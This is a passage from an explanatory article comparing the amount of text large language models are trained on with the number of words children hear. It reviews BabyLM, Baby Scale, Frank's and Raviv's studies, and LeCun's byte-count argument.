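|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 2,300 | 560 | 130 |
| 2021 | Gopher | 0.3 | 0.225 | 2,300 | 560 | 130 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 | 1.05 | 10,500 | 2,600 | 620 |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 15,000 | 3,800 | 880 |
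| 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 | 11.25 | 112,000 | 28,000 | 6,600 |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 | 27 | 270,000 | 68,000 | 16,000 |
| 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | over 35 | over 26 | 260,000 | 66,000 | 15,000 |

The last row comes from the model card for *LongCat-2.0*, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It seems to be the largest text training run that any developer has disclosed in 2026. Llama 4 Scout and MiMo-V2.6-Flash have higher token counts, but those counts include images.

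GPT-3's training text equaled about 130 lifetimes of steady reading and listening, and Qwen3's equaled about 16,000. Each column rises 120-fold between 2020 and 2025, then levels off.

### Checking published figures

Some writers express the gap in years. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Calculating such a figure requires dividing a model's training words by the words a person hears in a year, but the institute gives neither number. The figure fits a model trained on about a trillion words and a person who hears 30,000 words a day. It also nearly fits GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, counting each token as a word, and a child who hears 3.3 million words a year, which is Dupoux's total for the poorest American families.

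Another published figure, 821,250 years for a Llama 3.2 model, is easier to reconstruct. Meta trained the 1.23-billion-parameter version on up to 9 trillion tokens, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). Nine trillion words at 30,000 a day would take about 822,000 years, so the published figure probably counts each token as one word. At 0.75 words per token, the figure would be about 616,000 years.

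The two figures are therefore compatible. At the same daily rate, one corresponds to a training set of about a trillion words and the other to a set of nine trillion. The same calculation gives about 20,000 years for GPT-3 and 2.5 million for Qwen3.

The BabyLM Challenge's estimate of the gap also rose, from three or four orders of magnitude in 2023 (Warstadt and colleagues) to five to six in 2024, when *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues) appeared. Both papers compare models with a child who hears up to 100 million words by age 13. One trillion words is 10,000 times that total and ten trillion is 100,000 times, so models trained on "trillions of words" are trained on four to five orders of magnitude more words than the child hears.

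The 2023 range fits GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and Llama 3's ratio barely reaches five orders of magnitude. A ratio of six orders of magnitude would require 100 trillion words of training text, or about 133 trillion tokens, nearly four times Qwen3's count. Training text grew 7.5-fold from Llama 2 to Llama 3, less than one order of magnitude, so growth in training sets doesn't explain a jump of two orders of magnitude.

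### What the widening measures

The human totals are the same in every row of the table, so the ratio grows only because developers used more text. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with how much text a model needs. For example, training a small model on more text makes it better, and small models cost less to run.

If Meta had trained Llama 3 8B on the 160 billion tokens that DeepMind's rule recommends for a model of that size, the training text would have held 1,200 times as many words as the 13-year-old had taken in. Meta used 15 trillion tokens, which raised the ratio to 112,000 without making the way the model learned any worse.

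The rising ratio isn't evidence that models have become less data-efficient. To show that, researchers would have to train an older and a newer design on the same text and find that the newer one learned less. The ratio also isn't a measure of the minimum text a model needs to gain a particular ability. To find that minimum, researchers have to train models on much less text and test what they can do.

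### How much text a model needs

The BabyLM Challenge runs this kind of test. In 2023 the organisers supplied 10 million words for one track and 100 million for another. Over half the words came from transcribed or scripted speech. To test grammar, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For other tasks, entrants fine-tuned their models, training them further on examples of the task.

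The best 2023 entries used LTG-BERT, a design intended for small datasets. Warstadt and colleagues report that these entries beat Llama 2 on the challenge's evaluation, although Llama 2's training text was about 15,000 times the size of the 100-million-word set. In 2024 the organisers let teams choose their own text within the same limits. The winning design, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage.

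These results show that 100 million words can be enough to do well on grammar tests and, after fine-tuning, on some language tasks, but not that a small model can replace Llama 2. None of the 2024 tests required a model to write anything, and the organisers removed test items containing words that were rare in the training text. Large models routinely do tasks like these without fine-tuning, with at most a few examples in the prompt. When the organisers had tried this with their baseline models on the language-understanding tasks, the scores were often no better than chance.

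The word limit also applies only to the size of the dataset, so teams could train on the same text as often as they liked. Hu and colleagues found that scores rose strongly with training compute. A model that makes 20 passes over 100 million words processes 2 billion words, more than the lifetime total in the table.

*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used much less text. It trained models on transcripts of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families, using both single families and mixtures of families. The results below are for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar and world-knowledge tests.

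| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | World knowledge | Word similarity (correlation with human ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 models | 142,000 | 55% | 50% | 0.05 |
| The family with the most text | 726,000 | 58% | 50% | 0.04 |
| All 20 families, cut to a similar size | 734,000 | 57% | 50% | 0.04 |
| All 20 families, all text | 2.8 million | 67% | 50% | 0.15 |

Mixing families made little difference when the amount of text stayed the same, but nearly four times as much text raised the grammar score by about ten points. Scores for world knowledge stayed at chance throughout. Even the full set contains no more speech than an average child hears in about five months, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a model could learn from a whole childhood.

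Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of dialogue between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4. Scores for meaning and world knowledge improved faster with this text than with the family recordings. That suggests the kind of text matters as well as the amount. However, GPT-4 could only write the dialogues because OpenAI had trained it on far more words than any child hears.

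### Whether learning speeds up

Frank's August 2026 paper compares how learning changes as children and models take in more language. It uses vocabulary checklists that parents filled in at least three times for each of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Simplified, the model of a child's vocabulary is:

> log-odds of producing a word = child's starting level + κ × log(age) − difficulty of the word

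The odds of producing a given word are therefore proportional to age raised to the power κ. If κ is 1, a child twice as old has twice the odds, as expected if every word heard added the same amount of learning. Frank estimates that κ is between 10.6 and 13.3, depending on the group of children, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by roughly 1,500 to 10,000.

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of conversation with young children, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1, both during training and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of text. Each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the prediction error that more text could remove, whether the training set was small or large. The children's κ was still far higher when Frank estimated it with the method used for the models.

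This is good evidence that children and small standard models learn words differently, but it doesn't isolate the effect of input. Frank assumes that children hear words at a steady rate, so a child's age stands in for the amount heard. Children's memory and the speed at which they understand speech also improve with age, and either could make κ larger. The checklists measure what children say, which depends partly on their ability to speak. Results from models this small can't show whether a much larger model starts to learn new words faster after trillions of tokens.

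Raviv and colleagues seem to find the opposite. For each of eight children in their home-recording project, they trained a separate model on the speech around that child, in the order the child heard it. The models started with no knowledge of language. One part of each model learned to divide sound into short units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned once a model had correctly predicted its sounds at least 15 times.

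At 12 months, a child the researchers call Coral understood 97 of 649 words on a standard checklist. By 24 months, the model paired with Coral had learned nearly all 649, and the researchers estimate that Coral had too. Across the eight pairs, child and model reached the same vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days apart. The models' vocabularies grew slowly at first and then much faster, as the children's did.

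But the researchers had fitted the models to the children's progress. They set how often each model updated itself using the age when the child understood 50 words, and timed an increase in the model's learning rate to the age when the child knew about half of the checklist. The close match in timing is therefore partly a result of the fitting. The steepness of the curves, which they did not fit so directly, matched only partly.

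Both studies can be right, because Frank's models didn't speed up under ordinary training, while Raviv and colleagues adjusted theirs to follow each child's schedule. The studies also define learning differently, which matters because predicting the sounds of "milk" doesn't require knowing what milk is.

The infant recordings are still useful evidence on how much input a model needs. With 30% of each day's speech, Coral's model learned only 80 of the 649 words, and with 10% it learned none. Even with the full recordings, one pass wasn't enough, and the models needed about 25 to 30 exposures to each day's amount of speech. Most of these were replays of earlier days, which the researchers compare to the way sleep strengthens memories. Coral's recordings contain roughly 10 million words a year, so 25 exposures come to 250 million words, about 20 times Frank's upper bound for what a child hears.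 The input was also easier than real speech, because the researchers turned the transcripts into computer-generated audio without household noise.

### Why children may need fewer words

In 2023 Frank suggested three explanations for the gap, which could all be true. One is that evolution has given infants a head start, either as basic knowledge of objects and people or as brain structures that help them learn quickly. A count of words heard since birth leaves this out. Raviv and colleagues' models picked up speech sounds and word forms without built-in knowledge of language, but their experiment didn't test grammar or meaning, where a head start might matter more.

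Another explanation is that children can see, hear and touch the things people talk about. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* supports this to some extent. A fairly generic neural network, trained on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head-mounted camera, learned to match many words with the objects they name.

But sight can't be essential, because blind children learn language with little difficulty, as Hu and colleagues point out. They also cite evidence that seeing what words refer to speeds up learning. In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge's track for models trained on images and text, no entry beat the organisers' baselines, though this may be due more to the limits of current methods than to images being unhelpful.

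Frank's remaining explanation is social. Adults often simplify what they say to children and respond to what children do, while a model is pretrained on text that nobody adapted to it. Feng and colleagues found that features of conversation, along with the variety and distribution of words, helped predict which families' transcripts produced better models. Since those models were trained only on the transcripts, the study can't measure what a child gains from taking part in the conversation.

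Frank also warns that tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers tend to give children simple tasks with plenty of help but give models complex reasoning problems. Fairer tests wouldn't remove the gap, though, because adults can pass most of the tests used for language models after taking in far fewer words.

### Whether words are the right unit

If what children see counts as training data, a comparison in words leaves out most of it. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start the AI company AMI, argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than a chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports. LeCun supports the argument by counting bytes. The sum assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, that the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, and that a token takes up three bytes:

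> child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes
>
> model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By this count, the child and the model have taken in about the same amount of data. The usual objection is that raw visual data is highly redundant. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes but learns very little from most of them. If 99% of the visual bytes were predictable from earlier ones, the child's total would fall to about 1.2 × 10¹² bytes, roughly one-eightieth of the model's. Text is redundant too, but much less so. The comparison depends almost entirely on how much of the visual data one discounts, and there is no agreed figure.

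The byte count is also more relevant to learning how the physical world works than to learning language, because a blind child takes in almost none of those bytes and still learns to talk.

The problem with counting words is that much of a model's training text teaches things no child learns, such as computer code and dozens of languages. By the earlier estimate, only about 5.5 trillion words of Llama 3's text are general knowledge. Counting only those words cuts the ratio to a 13-year-old's input from 112,000 to 55,000. Even 55,000 is too high as a measure of what it takes to learn English, because much of the remaining text consists of facts that nobody needs in order to speak the language.
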